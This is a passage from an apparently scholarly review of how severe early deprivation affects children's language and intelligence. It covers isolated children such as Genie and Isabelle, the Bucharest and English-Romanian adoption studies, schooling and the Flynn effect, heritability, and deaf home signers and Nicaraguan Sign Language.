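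The records have gaps because the adults who saw the isolation were usually the ones responsible for it. Genie's mother sometimes said that Genie had spoken a few words as a baby and sometimes that she had never spoken. The children had also gone hungry, and most of them had been beaten or had spent years hardly moving. Hunger, beatings or lack of movement could each have slowed their development, even if they had had company.

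### Anna and Isabelle

In *Final Note on a Case of Extreme Isolation* (1947), the sociologist Kingsley Davis compared two American girls who were discovered within nine months of each other, both at about age six.

Anna was her mother's second child outside marriage, and her grandfather did not want her in his house. She passed through one home after another until she was five and a half months old, when her mother took her back to the grandfather's farm as a last resort. To avoid angering him, her mother kept her upstairs in an attic-like room, fed her almost nothing except cow's milk and seldom moved her. When Anna came out in early 1938, her legs were skeletal and her belly was swollen. She could not walk, talk or feed herself, made no gestures, and responded so little that people could hardly tell whether she could hear.

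After nearly two years of care, Anna could walk, feed herself and follow simple commands, but she still did not speak. In April 1940, when she was eight, the psychologist Francis Maxfield measured her mental age at 19 months. He warned that such tests are hard to interpret when a child's experience has been so unusual. She had begun to speak by the summer of 1941. A year later she talked mainly in phrases, and she built with blocks and tried to help other children. She died of jaundice in August 1942, aged ten and a half. Davis thought she had reached the level of a child of about two and a half.

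The other girl, whom researchers called Isabelle, was found in Ohio in November 1938. Her mother had been deaf since the age of two and did not speak. She and Isabelle had apparently lived mostly in a dark room, away from their relatives, and they communicated by gestures. Isabelle had rickets, a softening of the bones caused by poor food and lack of sunlight, and her legs were so bowed that she could barely get around. She croaked instead of speaking and was afraid of strangers, especially men. When somebody gave her a ball, she stroked the person's face with it. She first scored a mental age of 19 months on the Stanford-Binet intelligence test, and specialists thought nobody could teach her.

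Brown (2004), in *The Effects of Severe Global Deprivation on Language and Cognition*, describes how Marie Mason, a speech specialist, began teaching Isabelle words by naming things such as a ring, a watch and a doll, with gestures to help. After several days, Isabelle seemed to understand the words but did not say them. Mason then played with her, and within about a week Isabelle said "buh" for a ball.

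After that she progressed very fast, and was putting sentences together in a little over two months. Nine months later, she could recognise written words and sentences, write, add up to ten and retell a story. After another seven months, she knew between 1,500 and 2,000 words and was asking complicated questions. According to Davis, she had reached a normal level by the age of eight and a half, covering in two years the stages that usually take six. At 14, she had finished the sixth grade of an ordinary school, which American children usually finish at about 12.

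It is less clear how normal Isabelle's test results were. Davis reports that her IQ trebled in a year and a half. A mental age of 19 months at six and a half is an IQ of about 24 on the old formula, so if this was the starting point, trebling would have brought her only to the low seventies. Davis gives no later score, and he seems to base his judgement mainly on her speech and schoolwork.

In 1940, before comparing the two girls, Davis suggested that hardly any child could learn to speak and think normally after long isolation in early life. Isabelle's recovery showed that this was wrong, at least for isolation up to the age of six. It also made him wonder why Anna had learned so slowly. Anna may have been disabled from birth. Her mother scored an IQ of 50, but Davis considered this suggestive at most. Anna also never had prolonged, expert teaching like Isabelle's. She lived in a county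 home for over a year and a half and then in a home for disabled children. Mason suggested to Davis that Anna might have developed much faster if someone had taught her to speak earlier.

The girls had also had very different company, though Davis does not offer this as an explanation. Vygotsky thought that a baby's reach becomes a gesture because somebody responds to it. Isabelle's mother could respond to her every day, whereas Anna had almost nobody. Isabelle may therefore have left the dark room already knowing that people can tell each other things, and needed to learn only that they can do it with sounds. If so, she had received part of an upbringing, and her case cannot show that a child could recover after having had none.

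### The Czech twins

*Severe Deprivation in Twins* (Koluchova, 1972) describes identical twin boys, born in 1960, whose mother died soon after their birth. They spent most of their infancy in children's homes. Their father then remarried, and for five and a half years the boys lived in a small, unheated closet. Their stepmother at times locked them in the cellar instead. She beat them and forbade the other children in the house to talk to them. They slept on a plastic sheet on the floor, and their only toys were a few building bricks. Neighbours heard howling from the cellar but did not want trouble with the stepmother.

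In August 1967, the father took one of the boys to a doctor and asked for a certificate saying the boy was unfit to start school. The boy was almost seven but looked about three and could hardly walk. The doctor insisted that someone investigate the family, and in December the authorities removed both boys.

At seven years and three months, the twins had a mental age of about three. They communicated with each other mainly by gestures, could repeat only two or three words at a time, and could not answer questions even when they seemed to understand them. Traffic and moving toys terrified them. They did not know what pictures were, so psychologists showed them pictures of the same size and colour as real objects. After many comparisons, the boys understood the connection and began to apply it to other pictures.

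The boys tried to imitate adults' speech, and their play soon became imitative too. Heyes's theory predicts that an isolated child will at first have trouble copying others. These boys do not disprove it, because each had been able to copy his brother.

At the trial, the stepmother claimed that the boys had been disabled since infancy. Pinel and Itard had disputed the same question about Victor, but the court had much better evidence. A panel of specialists followed the twins for six months, and Koluchova and her colleagues concluded that neglect had caused their condition. The boys had been normal at 11 months and had begun to catch up as soon as they left the house. The court sentenced the stepmother to four years in prison.

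From the age of eight, the boys took the Wechsler test for children once a year. The verbal part consists of questions, and the performance part consists of tasks such as puzzles and blocks.

| Age | Twin P: verbal | Twin P: performance | Twin P: full scale | Twin J: verbal | Twin J: performance | Twin J: full scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years 4 months | 80 | 83 | 80 | 69 | 80 | 72 |
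| 9 years | 84 | 83 | 82 | 75 | 76 | 73 |
| 10 years | 97 | 85 | 91 | 94 | 86 | 89 |
| 11 years | 97 | 93 | 95 | 96 | 90 | 93 |

The largest gains came between the ages of nine and ten and were mostly verbal. The boys had joined a foster family in July 1969, just before they turned nine, and started school that September. Lessons and conversation probably helped most with the verbal questions, and taking the same test every year may also have helped a little.

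Koluchova also reports that the twins' mental age rose by three years in the 15 months before September 1969. Some of this rise may be due to a change of test. In June 1968, their mental age was about four on the earlier scales. Seven months later, their first Wechsler scores corresponded to mental ages of about six and six and a half. They are unlikely to have learned that much in seven months, though they were clearly catching up quickly. They soon outperformed their classmates at a school for disabled children and moved to an ordinary school, in a class with children three years younger.

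The twins' recovery lasted, according to Brown's summary of Koluchova's 1991 follow-up, *Severely deprived twins after 22 years of observation*. At 18, they had IQs of 114 and 112. By 30, both had married, had many friends and remained close to their foster family. One was then working as a tutor and the other as a technician.

Chollet's claim that children who miss a normal upbringing cannot learn afterwards is therefore false for these boys and, as far as her teachers could tell, for Isabelle. He was writing about children who grow up in the wild, but growing up in a closet is hardly better. However, the twins had received nearly a year of ordinary institutional care and always had each other. Koluchova assumed that this companionship helped them endure conditions that would have harmed a single child more.

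### Genie

Davis guessed that nobody could recover fully from isolation that lasted until age 15, and that the limit might be as low as 10. Genie was 13 years and seven months old when Los Angeles authorities learned of her in November 1970.

Her father had begun to confine her when she was about 20 months old. He kept her alone in a dark bedroom, tied to a child's toilet for about 13 hours a day, and at night he usually tied her into a sleeping bag. He beat her if she made a noise and forbade her mother and brother to speak to her. She lived on baby food, cereal and other soft food, and never had enough. She could occasionally play with a few plastic containers, some spools of thread or two raincoats that hung in the room.

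In her first months in hospital, Genie did about as well on developmental tests as a one-year-old. A team of linguists led by Victoria Fromkin of the University of California, Los Angeles, began to study her in 1971, and Susan Curtiss, a graduate student, did much of the testing. Genie learned hundreds of words, including names for colours and shapes that young children usually learn only after their grammar is more advanced. She also became very good at communicating without words. But her sentences stayed short and mostly lacked the word endings and small words that English uses to show tense or ask a question. A typical one was "Applesauce buy store."

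Later she used her new words to describe how her father had hit her with a piece of wood. She therefore remembered these events from a time when she had almost no language.

Genie's results on non-verbal tests were very uneven. She was poor at remembering things in order but did as well as adults at recognising a whole object or face from fragments. This is some evidence against the theory that visual understanding depends on years of handling things, although she had moved about and touched things before her confinement. According to Curtiss, her mental age on non-verbal tests rose by about a year for each year after her rescue. This is an ordinary rate of growth, so it did not close the gap between her and other children her age. Isabelle and the twins, by contrast, learned much faster than ordinary children.

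The linguists also tested which half of Genie's brain processed speech by playing two different words at once, one to each ear. Each ear sends its strongest signals to the opposite half of the brain, and most right-handed people do better with the right ear because the left half handles most of their language. Genie, who was right-handed, identified the words in her left ear almost perfectly but did badly with those in her right, though she could hear well with either ear alone. The researchers inferred that the left half of her brain had lost the ability to learn language because it had never received any. But injury to the left half early in life could have produced the same result, and no one had tested her before her isolation.

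There were some reasons to suspect an earlier disability. Genie needed a blood transfusion the day after she was born because her blood was incompatible with her mother's. When she was 14 months old, a doctor who saw her during an illness thought she might be mentally disabled but said he could not be sure. Later, a researcher who recorded her brain activity during sleep found an unusual pattern, which he took as a sign of disability from birth. Curtiss replied that a severely disabled child does not gain a full year of mental age every year, as Genie had. This is good evidence against a severe general disability, but it does not exclude a narrower problem with language.

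Genie's care was also unstable. After leaving the hospital, she lived briefly with her teacher and then for almost four years with the family of the scientist who led the research. Soon after she turned 18, she went back to her mother, who could not cope. She then lived in a series of institutions and foster homes, where people abused her again. She quickly lost much of the language and behaviour she had learned. In January 1978, her mother stopped all testing.

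### Peter Jones and the accounts of Genie's grammar

Genie's failure to master grammar became a standard argument for a critical period in language. Brown explains that in papers from 1979 onwards, Curtiss described Genie's speech as largely lacking grammatical endings and complex structure, and implied that her language had stopped developing between the ages of 14 and 18. In *Contradictions and Unanswered Questions in the Genie Case* (1995), the linguist Peter Jones compared these papers with Curtiss's detailed 1977 book and reported serious discrepancies. He read the book as showing that Genie could acquire English grammar and was still acquiring it at 18. He also argued that the later papers had no new data to justify their more pessimistic account.

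If Jones is right that Genie's grammar was still improving when the research stopped, her case is poor evidence for a critical period, because the research did not establish the limit of what she could learn. Brown adds that traumatic events interrupted her learning and concludes that no one knows how far she might have progressed in a stable home.

Even allowing for Jones's criticism, Genie still spoke far less grammatically after almost five years of help than Isabelle did after two. This would also fit a sensitive period that never closes completely. Her case cannot show whether age was the reason, because so much else had happened to her. Deaf people who are first exposed to a language late, after an otherwise ordinary childhood, provide a much better test.

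### Which differences go with recovery

The four cases differ in almost every respect that might matter.

| | Anna | Isabelle | Czech twins | Genie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at rescue | Almost 6 | About 6½ | 7 | 13 years 7 months |
| Company during isolation | Almost none | Deaf mother, who gestured to her | Each other | Almost none |
| Care before isolation | 5½ months in changing homes | None known | 11 months of normal development | About 20 months, with growing neglect |
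| Nutrition and injury | Severe malnutrition, almost no movement | Poor diet, rickets | Poor diet, rickets, beatings | Severe malnutrition, restraint, beatings |
| Possible earlier disability | Suspected, partly from her mother's IQ | Suspected at first, then very unlikely | Alleged at the trial, but specialists rejected it | Suspected and disputed |
| Later care | Institutions, little expert teaching | Intensive teaching | Children's home, then a loving foster family | Expert attention, then instability and abuse |
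| Mental growth after rescue | Roughly half a year per year at most | About 3 years per year | Over 2 years per year at first | About 1 year per year |
| Outcome | Level of about 2½ at the age of 10 | Normal schooling at 14 | IQs above average, work and marriage | Limited grammar, later decline |

The children who recovered had someone who communicated with them during their isolation, and they received better care afterwards. There was also less reason to suspect that they had a disability, and they had been less severely malnourished, as far as the records show. Age at rescue does not explain the differences in recovery by itself, since Anna was the youngest when rescued and learned the least. The length of earlier care does not explain them either. Genie spent longer with her family before her confinement than the twins spent in their first children's home, and Isabelle apparently had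 never lived outside the dark room before her rescue.

The psychiatrist David Skuse compared these cases with two others in his review, *Extreme deprivation in early childhood* (1984). He concluded that deprived children have an excellent chance of recovery unless they also have a genetic or congenital disorder or have been severely malnourished. He considered language more vulnerable than most other abilities, but Brown reports that he found several of the children reached almost normal language for their age within a few years of rescue.

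One of his additional cases was the twins Alice and Beth, who were almost five when their isolation ended. At six, they had nearly normal language for their age and IQs in the normal range. The other was a family he had studied himself. Louise, whose isolation ended when she was three and a half, spoke and understood language normally for her age at 14. Her younger sister Mary did much worse, although she came from the same home and left it younger. Deprivation alone is therefore unlikely to explain Mary's outcome, and the sisters' case also suggests that having a companion is not enough to ensure recovery. But every child in Skuse's review who recovered had a companion during their isolation, so none of these cases shows that a child can recover after growing up completely alone.

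Skuse's condition about earlier disorders is reasonable but difficult to apply. Doctors rarely knew about a disorder before the isolation and often came to suspect one because the child had failed to catch up. If they diagnose a disorder whenever a child does not recover, no case can disprove the rule that healthy children recover. Testing the rule requires evidence that does not depend on the child's recovery, such as a medical record from infancy or a genetic test. The twins had such a record, but Anna and Genie had only disputed signs of an earlier disorder.

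Patterns can also easily appear by chance in so few cases. Suppose that two children recover and two do not, and that researchers compare them on six characteristics, each found in exactly two of the four. Even if the characteristics are independent of one another and have no effect on recovery, each has a one-in-six chance of belonging to exactly the two children who recovered. The chance that at least one of the six does is about two in three.

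In the real cases, the characteristics also tend to occur together. A parent who leaves a child entirely alone is likely to neglect the child's food as well, and a child who has had no company may be harder to teach and to place with a good family. Brown also points out that researchers followed only the Czech twins into adulthood, so some of the other children who recovered may have developed problems later. To separate the effects of age, company and later care, researchers need many children who left similar deprivation at different ages and went to homes of similar quality. Some orphanages have unintentionally provided such groups.

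## Orphanages, adoption and schooling

When Romania's communist government fell in December 1989, tens of thousands of children were living in state institutions. Researchers have followed two groups of them into adulthood, one in Bucharest and one in England. The children had more company than Anna or Genie, but far less attention than a family gives. Each carer looked after many infants, and the staff seldom played with them. The infants ate, slept and used the toilet on a fixed timetable. Because so many children lived this way, researchers could compare those who left with those who stayed, and those who left early with those who left late.

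### A lottery for foster families

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project began in 2001, after a Romanian minister asked for evidence on alternatives to institutions. Researchers screened 187 children in the city's six institutions for the very young and excluded 51 who had genetic syndromes, signs of fetal alcohol syndrome, very small heads or similar conditions. They drew numbers from a hat to assign half of the other 136, aged 6 to 31 months, to foster families and half to the usual care. Bucharest had almost no foster care, so the project recruited and paid 56 families.

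This was the "forbidden" experiment in reverse, since the researchers gave company to deprived children instead of taking it from healthy ones. They also left the authorities free to move any child out of an institution later. These are the average scores of the two groups and of Romanian children who had never lived in an institution:

| Age at testing | Usual care | Foster care | Never in an institution |
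|---|---|---|---|
| 3½ | 77 | 86 | 103 |
| 4½ | 73 | 81 | 109 |
| 18 | 65 | 73 | 95 |

Scores at the same age are safer to compare than scores at different ages, because the children took a different test at each age. At 18, they took a test designed for younger children, because many had scored too low for a harder test to measure.

Humphreys, King and colleagues (2022), in *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, estimated that foster care gave an advantage of nine IQ points at age 18. Only 95 of the original children contributed to this result, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from about one point to 17. The difference was largest in verbal comprehension, at 11 points. The differences in working memory and reasoning about shapes could have been due to chance.

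*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023) gives a firmer estimate by pooling all the tests from the age of two and a half onwards. In this analysis, foster care raised IQ by 0.39 standard deviations, or roughly six to eight points given how widely these children's scores varied. The effect did not shrink as the children grew up, whereas the gains from many early education programmes fade within a few years.

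Children who moved to a foster family earlier did better. At four and a half, those who had moved before the age of two scored about 86 on average, those who moved between 24 and 30 months scored 78, and the eight who moved later scored 72. The researchers decided that the data fitted "the earlier the better", a simpler rule than the sensitive period ending at about two that they had first considered. At 18, each month's delay was associated with a score 0.8 points lower, or about ten points for a year, though this result was of borderline statistical significance.

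*Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care* (2026), the latest follow-up, reports that the foster care group had a higher body mass index and larger waists at an average age of 22.6. Rapid growth after early deprivation may have its own health risks.

### What the lottery rules out

Nobody could tell whether Anna learned more slowly than Isabelle because of her isolation, her teaching or a disability she was born with. The draw in Bucharest largely removes this difficulty. A hidden disability could be more common in one group only by luck, and statisticians can calculate how often luck would produce a difference as large as the one observed. When Humphreys and colleagues also adjusted for the children's scores before the draw, the foster care group still scored seven points higher. An earlier disability, which Lévi-Strauss suspected in wild children,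 cannot explain this difference.

The nine points probably understate the effect of growing up in a family. The researchers analysed every child as part of their original group, wherever the child later lived. By the age of four and a half, only 20 of the 68 children in the usual-care group were still in institutions, and by 18 all but 13 had gone to families. Of the 65 foster children, 37 had left their first foster home. The study therefore mostly compared children who joined a family early with children who joined one later.

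The gap of 26 points between the young people who had ever lived in an institution and those who had not is much larger, but these two groups were not randomly assigned. The institutionalised children had weighed over half a kilogram less at birth, and their mothers may have eaten worse or had less medical care, so some of the gap may have existed before the children entered an institution. *Interventions that address institutional child maltreatment* examined six reports from the trial and rated each as raising some concerns about bias.

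The lottery also cannot show which part of family life raised the scores, because a foster family relieves three kinds of deprivation at once. *Electroencephalogram activity related to psychopathological and neuropsychological symptoms in institutionalised minors* (2025) describes these as poor food and health care, too little stimulation, and no lasting relationship with an adult.

Humphreys and colleagues tried to separate them statistically. The quality of care observed in early childhood accounted for 49% of the effect on IQ at 18, and how securely the child was attached to a caregiver at three and a half accounted for 71%. These shares overlap because good care helps to produce a secure attachment. Height, weight and head size did not account for the effect, which is some evidence against nutrition as the main cause. However, attachment was not randomly assigned. A more alert child may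 attract warmer care, so some of the influence may run from the child to the caregiver. The researchers accept that food, schools or neighbourhoods could also have contributed.

### Adoption into English families

The English and Romanian Adoptees study has followed 165 children who came to England from Romania between 1990 and 1992, when they were up to three and a half years old. It compares them with 52 children born in the United Kingdom and adopted before six months of age. *Early severe institutional deprivation is associated with a persistent variant* describes the Romanian institutions as ranging from "poor to appalling", with bad food and hygiene and little or no personal care.

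These children were not randomly assigned, so the study relies on how they entered and left the institutions. *Severe psychosocial deprivation in early childhood is associated with increased DNA methylation* notes that most entered within weeks of birth, which makes an obvious disability an unlikely reason for their admission. *Do natural experiments have an important future* adds that virtually no child left before the government fell, so those who stayed longest were not simply the ones nobody wanted. This is a good argument, though adopters could still choose among the children they saw.

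Children who left the orphanages within six months did about as well as the British adoptees. Those who stayed longer had far more problems, and *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* (2025) describes a step increase in problems at six months that appears at all ages. In 2006, Celia Beckett and colleagues reported that the children who had stayed longer scored about 15 points lower at age 11. Whether these children had left at one year old or at three made little difference.

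This pattern looks like a sensitive period in the second half of the first year, but it could also mean that about six months of deprivation is enough to do most of the harm. These explanations can't be separated in this study because nearly all the children entered at birth, so a child's age on leaving was also the length of the deprivation.

By their early twenties, the adoptees no longer had an unusually high rate of cognitive impairment, defined as an IQ below 80. Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems*, found that IQ generally rose between age 11 and adulthood, most of all in those who had been deprived for longest. It also rose more in children who had received special educational support, though the study cannot show that the support caused the larger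 rise.

Some of the rise may come from how the study measured it. The participants took four subtests as children but only two short ones as adults, and a quarter of the sample had dropped out. Extreme scores also tend to move towards the average when people retake a test. If most of the rise is real, these children needed more than ten years in a family to catch up, and a psychologist who tested them at 11 would have underestimated their later ability.

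Other problems lasted. *The adult outcome of childhood quasi‐autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation* reports that 26 of the 101 adoptees who had spent more than six months in deprivation had marked autistic features in childhood. Many remained inattentive and overactive, or were too friendly with strangers. Depression and anxiety appeared later, and *Why does early childhood deprivation increase the risk for depression and anxiety* attributes them partly to unemployment and difficult friendships. Extreme deprivation therefore seems able to produce something like autism, so autistic behaviour in a child from an orphanage, or in a feral child, does not prove that the child was disabled before losing human company.

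In 2020, Nuria Mackes and colleagues compared brain scans of 67 of the Romanian adoptees with scans of 21 British adoptees. The Romanian group's brains were on average 8.6% smaller, and each extra month in an institution was associated with a further reduction of about 0.3%. *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?* reports that the differences in brain structure partly explained the Romanian adoptees' lower IQs and their symptoms of attention deficit. The lower IQs are consistent with the recovery from cognitive impairment, because a group's average can stay somewhat low while few of its members score below 80.

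The English adoptees ended up with much higher scores than the children in Bucharest, though the exact difference is unknown because the two studies used different tests. Later care may be one reason for the gap. The English families were generally well off and stable, while most of the Bucharest foster children changed homes. Among the Bucharest foster children, those who stayed with their first foster family did best. Staying may have helped them learn, but families may also find it harder to keep a child who learns slowly.

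### Grammar after a late start

IQ tests are a poor measure of grammar, which Genie never mastered. Brown studied grammar in a small number of Romanian children adopted at around age four or later. For two years, she interviewed the families, tested the children and analysed their speech in detail. The children were behind in everything at first, but their grammar in spontaneous speech and their ability to hold a conversation appeared to develop normally. She concluded that severely deprived children provide no evidence of a critical period for learning a first language.

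Her results make it unlikely that a child needs rich conversation before age four to learn grammar. They are less informative about a critical period that ends later, because children of four or five could still be well inside it. The children had also presumably overheard some Romanian from the staff and one another. Everyday speech can also hide weaknesses, since speakers tend to avoid constructions they find difficult. In the English study, the adoptees with autistic features had lasting difficulty expressing themselves.

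### Institutions and gross deprivation

Michael Rutter, the psychiatrist who led the English study for many years, compared institutions in Romania, Greece and China to find out whether institutional care itself harms children or only gross deprivation does. Studying an institution where children have good food and toys but no parent can help answer this.

Panayiota Vorria and colleagues studied children from the Metera centre in Athens, where infants had adequate food and medical care but shared their carers with several others. At four, about two years after adoption, the children scored somewhat lower on cognitive tests than children who had always lived with their own families, but their delays were far smaller than those seen in Romania. Physical care was also adequate in the Hong Kong orphanages from which girls came to Britain in the 1960s. In middle age, these women had about as good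 mental health as other British women, but researchers studied mainly their well-being, so this is weak evidence about intelligence.

In the 1970s, Barbara Tizard and colleagues tested children who had lived in English residential nurseries since infancy. The nurseries had books, toys and enough staff to talk to the children, but the staff changed constantly and avoided close relationships. By the age of four and a half, a typical child had had about 50 carers. The children's IQs were still average, but many had trouble forming attachments.

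This finding is hard to reconcile with the Bucharest analysis, in which attachment accounted for most of the gain in IQ. Perhaps the securely attached children in Bucharest were also the ones whom somebody talked to and played with. Children in the English nurseries were talked to but lacked such attachments, and their intelligence seems to have developed normally. If so, upbringing contributes to intelligence mainly through language and stimulation, while a lasting relationship matters more for emotional life. But Tizard's groups were small and the children were not randomly assigned to them, so this remains a reasonable guess.

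### Ordinary homes, schools and generations

Differences between ordinary environments also affect IQ, though usually less. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of schooling raises IQ by one to five points.

People who stay at school longer often had higher scores to begin with, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the benefit. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob therefore used three kinds of study. Studies that allowed for an earlier IQ score found a gain of about one point per year of schooling. Studies of laws that forced pupils to stay at school longer found about two points per year. In Norway, for example, local authorities lengthened compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times, so researchers could compare young men who differed mainly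 in where and when they grew up. Studies of children of nearly the same age who fell on either side of the birthday cut-off for starting school found about five points per year. Those children took the tests while still at school, so part of their larger gain may fade.

Education may also teach particular skills without much changing the general ability to learn. In 2015, Ritchie and colleagues tested this on Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and further tests in old age. The benefits of schooling were better described as gains on specific tests than as a gain in general ability. The difference matters less for a child like Isabelle, because people need words and numbers to learn almost anything else.

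Adoption changes much more than a child's schooling. Kenneth Kendler and colleagues (2015) compared 436 pairs of Swedish brothers, one raised by their biological parents and the other by adoptive parents, who were usually better educated. At about 18, the adopted brothers' IQs averaged 4.4 points higher. In France, Michel Duyme and colleagues (1999) followed 65 neglected or abused children whose IQs had averaged 77 before they were adopted between the ages of four and six. In adolescence, they averaged 85 if their adoptive parents had low-status occupations and 98 if they had high-status ones. The researchers had selected children with low scores, so some rise was likely in any case. That would not explain why children in higher-status homes gained more, unless agencies had placed the more promising children there.

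Test scores have also risen across whole populations over generations, a trend called the Flynn effect after the political scientist James Flynn. Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek (2015) estimated the rise at 2.8 points a decade for most of the twentieth century. Dutch conscripts gained about 20 points on a reasoning test between 1952 and 1982. In Norway, scores rose and later fell. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) found both trends among brothers in the same families, which suggests that the cause was the environment rather than changes in who was having children. Plausible causes of the rise include better schools, better health, smaller families and more practice with abstract puzzles. If practice contributed, the rise is partly a gain in test-taking skill.

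The comparisons below are ordered roughly from the most deprived children to the least. The differences can't be added together, because the studies used different tests and the causes overlap.

| What researchers compared | Difference in IQ | How they separated cause from selection |
|---|---|---|
| Any time in a Bucharest institution against none, at 18 | 26 points | They could not fully do so |
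| More than six months of deprivation against less, English adoptees at 11 | About 15 points | Early entry, and almost no exits before 1989 |
| Early foster care against usual care, Bucharest at 18 | 9 points | Random assignment |
| Neglected French children before and after adoption | 8 to 20 points | Comparison of adoptive families |
| Swedish brothers, adopted against raised at home | 4 points | Same biological parents |
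| One extra year of school | 1 to 5 points | Laws, birthdays and earlier scores |
| People born 30 years apart | About 8 points | Brothers, in Norway |

### Why high heritability does not limit these effects

Studies of twins seem at first to contradict these findings. Heritability is the share of the differences within a population that goes with genetic differences:

h² = (variance due to genes) / (total variance)

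Claire Haworth and colleagues (2010) combined data on 11,000 pairs of twins and estimated the heritability of general cognitive ability at 41% at age nine and 66% at 17. Heritability is the share of the differences among people in a population that is due to genetic differences. It doesn't measure how much upbringing can change intelligence, although many people take such figures to mean that upbringing can change only the remaining third.

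But heritability describes differences between people, not how far everyone's score could move. Suppose genes account for three quarters of the differences in IQ among a group of children whose average is 100. If the same institution had taken them all in at birth and lowered every score by 25 points, their average would be 75, but the differences between them would be the same and heritability would still be 75%. Height is also highly heritable, yet people in many countries have grown much taller as food and health have improved.

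The calculation is harder to reconcile with the Flynn effect. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, or a variance of 225. If genes account for 75% of that variance, environments account for about 56, which is a standard deviation of 7.5 points. For the Dutch to gain 20 points, the average conscript of 1982 would then need to have had a better environment than more than 99% of conscripts in 1952. Flynn and the economist William Dickens proposed a solution in 2001. A child who learns slightly faster than others reads more, gets into harder classes and makes cleverer friends, all of which raise the score further. In twin studies, the whole advantage counts as genetic because it began with a genetic difference, even though much of it came through the environment. A small improvement in everyone's surroundings could set off the same process across a population.

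Twin studies also include few children from places like the Bucharest institutions, since most twins grow up in families that talk to them and send them to school. When nearly everyone has enough of something, it explains few of the differences between them, just as vitamin C explains little of the variation in health among people who all eat fruit. A heritability estimate from ordinary English homes therefore cannot predict what would happen to a child nobody spoke to.

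## Deaf children who grew up without a language

Children from forests, locked rooms and orphanages grew up with little or no language, but most had also gone without enough food, affection or safety. A profoundly deaf child in a hearing family may be well fed, loved and safe, yet perceive almost nothing of what people say. Over 90% of deaf children have hearing parents, who rarely know a sign language. Goico and Horton (2023), in *Homesign*, explain that researchers turned to deaf children because the cases of Genie and Victor of Aveyron could not show the effect of lacking language alone.

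Deaf children of signing parents reach the usual milestones of mental development if they get enough signing early on, as Begby (2023) notes in *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects*. This suggests that deafness itself does not slow a child's thinking. Some confounds remain. Meningitis, for instance, can destroy a child's hearing and also injure the brain. Some families were also inattentive. *From iconic handshapes to grammatical contrasts* follows Julio, a deaf boy whose relatives were not very engaged with him.

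### Gesture systems that children create

Deaf children who cannot learn the speech around them and are never exposed to a sign language make up gestures to communicate with their families. Researchers call these gestures home sign. In the 1970s, many American schools taught deaf children only to speak and lip-read, and advised parents not to sign to them. The psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow and her colleagues filmed some of these children, mostly under five, as they played with toys and looked at books.

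The children used the same gesture for the same thing on different occasions. They built their gestures from a limited set of handshapes and movements, which they recombined much as speakers recombine parts of words. They also put gestures in a consistent order. For example, they typically indicated the food before making the gesture for eating. Children in China and Turkey followed similar patterns, although the languages spoken around them order words differently.

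The children are unlikely to have simply copied their mothers, who gestured as they talked, because the mothers' gestures lacked the patterns found in the children's. In a later comparison of seven home-signing children in Nicaragua, where people gesture a great deal, and four in the United States, the children's gestures had a more complex structure than their relatives' in both countries. Carrigan and Coppola (2017) tested how well relatives understood the home sign of deaf adults in Nicaragua. Mothers understood it rather poorly, and deaf users of American Sign Language (ASL) who had never met the home signers did better, which suggests that the mothers had not taught it.

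Recent studies have found more of this structure. Kita, Brentari and Goldin-Meadow (2025) report in *Deaf homesigners can create the foundations of phonetics and phonology* that children's handshapes fall into distinct types, as the sounds of a spoken language do. *Emergent Morphology in Child Homesign* describes four children, about eight years old on average, who each developed something like the singular and plural forms of words. But Goldin-Meadow does not regard home sign as a full language. It has no system for marking tense, for instance, and no community that uses it and passes it on.

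Goico and Horton describe a newer group of researchers who object to calling home signers isolated or without language. These researchers have spent long periods with deaf people in places such as Peru, Guatemala and Nepal, watching them build houses, play games and tell stories. Their work usefully corrects earlier research, because the early films showed small children with a researcher and could easily leave out what siblings and neighbours contributed. Home signers have had human company and someone to answer their gestures, but they lack a language that other people share.

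### How Nicaraguan Sign Language arose

Before the 1970s, most deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another. In 1977, a centre for special education in Managua took in about 50 deaf children, and many more followed in the 1980s. The teachers concentrated on Spanish, which the children mostly failed to learn. But the children gestured to one another, and within a few years their different home signs had grown into a common system.

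Researchers divide the signers into cohorts by when they arrived. The first cohort arrived in the late 1970s and early 1980s and had only one another to learn from. The second arrived from the mid-1980s on and learned from the first. According to Kocab, Senghas and Snedeker (2016), each new group of children adds complexity that the adults evidently do not pick up, so older signers still use something close to an earlier stage of the language.

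In 2004, Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek asked 30 signers to describe a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a street. Hearing Nicaraguans show this in one gesture, circling the hand as it descends, and first-cohort signers usually did the same. Later cohorts more often made one sign for rolling and another for going down. Separate signs resemble the event less but are more useful, because signers can combine each of them with other signs. *Referential shift in Nicaraguan Sign Language* compares eight first-cohort signers with ten from the second and finds a shift from separate signs towards using space to show which character is acting.

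The children had no adult model for this grammar, so they must have contributed something themselves. They may have inherited expectations about how languages work, or they may have been good at finding and extending patterns. If each child learns the regular parts of a system more easily than the irregular ones, the system will become more regular each time a new group learns it. Either way, the language took many children and more than one cohort to develop, and a single home signer does not get as far even in a lifetime.

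### Adults who learned their first language late

Many deaf people eventually learn a sign language at school or as adults. *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills* summarises work in which Elissa Newport tested 30 deaf adults who had used ASL every day for at least 30 years. All of them understood basic word order almost perfectly, but those who had started after the age of 12 often left out or misused the parts of signs that carry grammatical information. Those who had started between the ages of four and six did better, though not as well as those who had signed from birth.

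Foreign languages are also harder to learn late, so in 1993 Rachel Mayberry tested whether these results showed only that ASL is hard for people who start at 12. She studied 36 deaf adults. Twenty-seven were born deaf and had begun to learn ASL as their first language at ages from infancy to late childhood. The other nine were born hearing, learned English, lost their hearing in late childhood and only then learned ASL. Everyone was asked to repeat long, complex ASL sentences, and the nine who already knew English did better than those who had started ASL at the same age without an earlier language.

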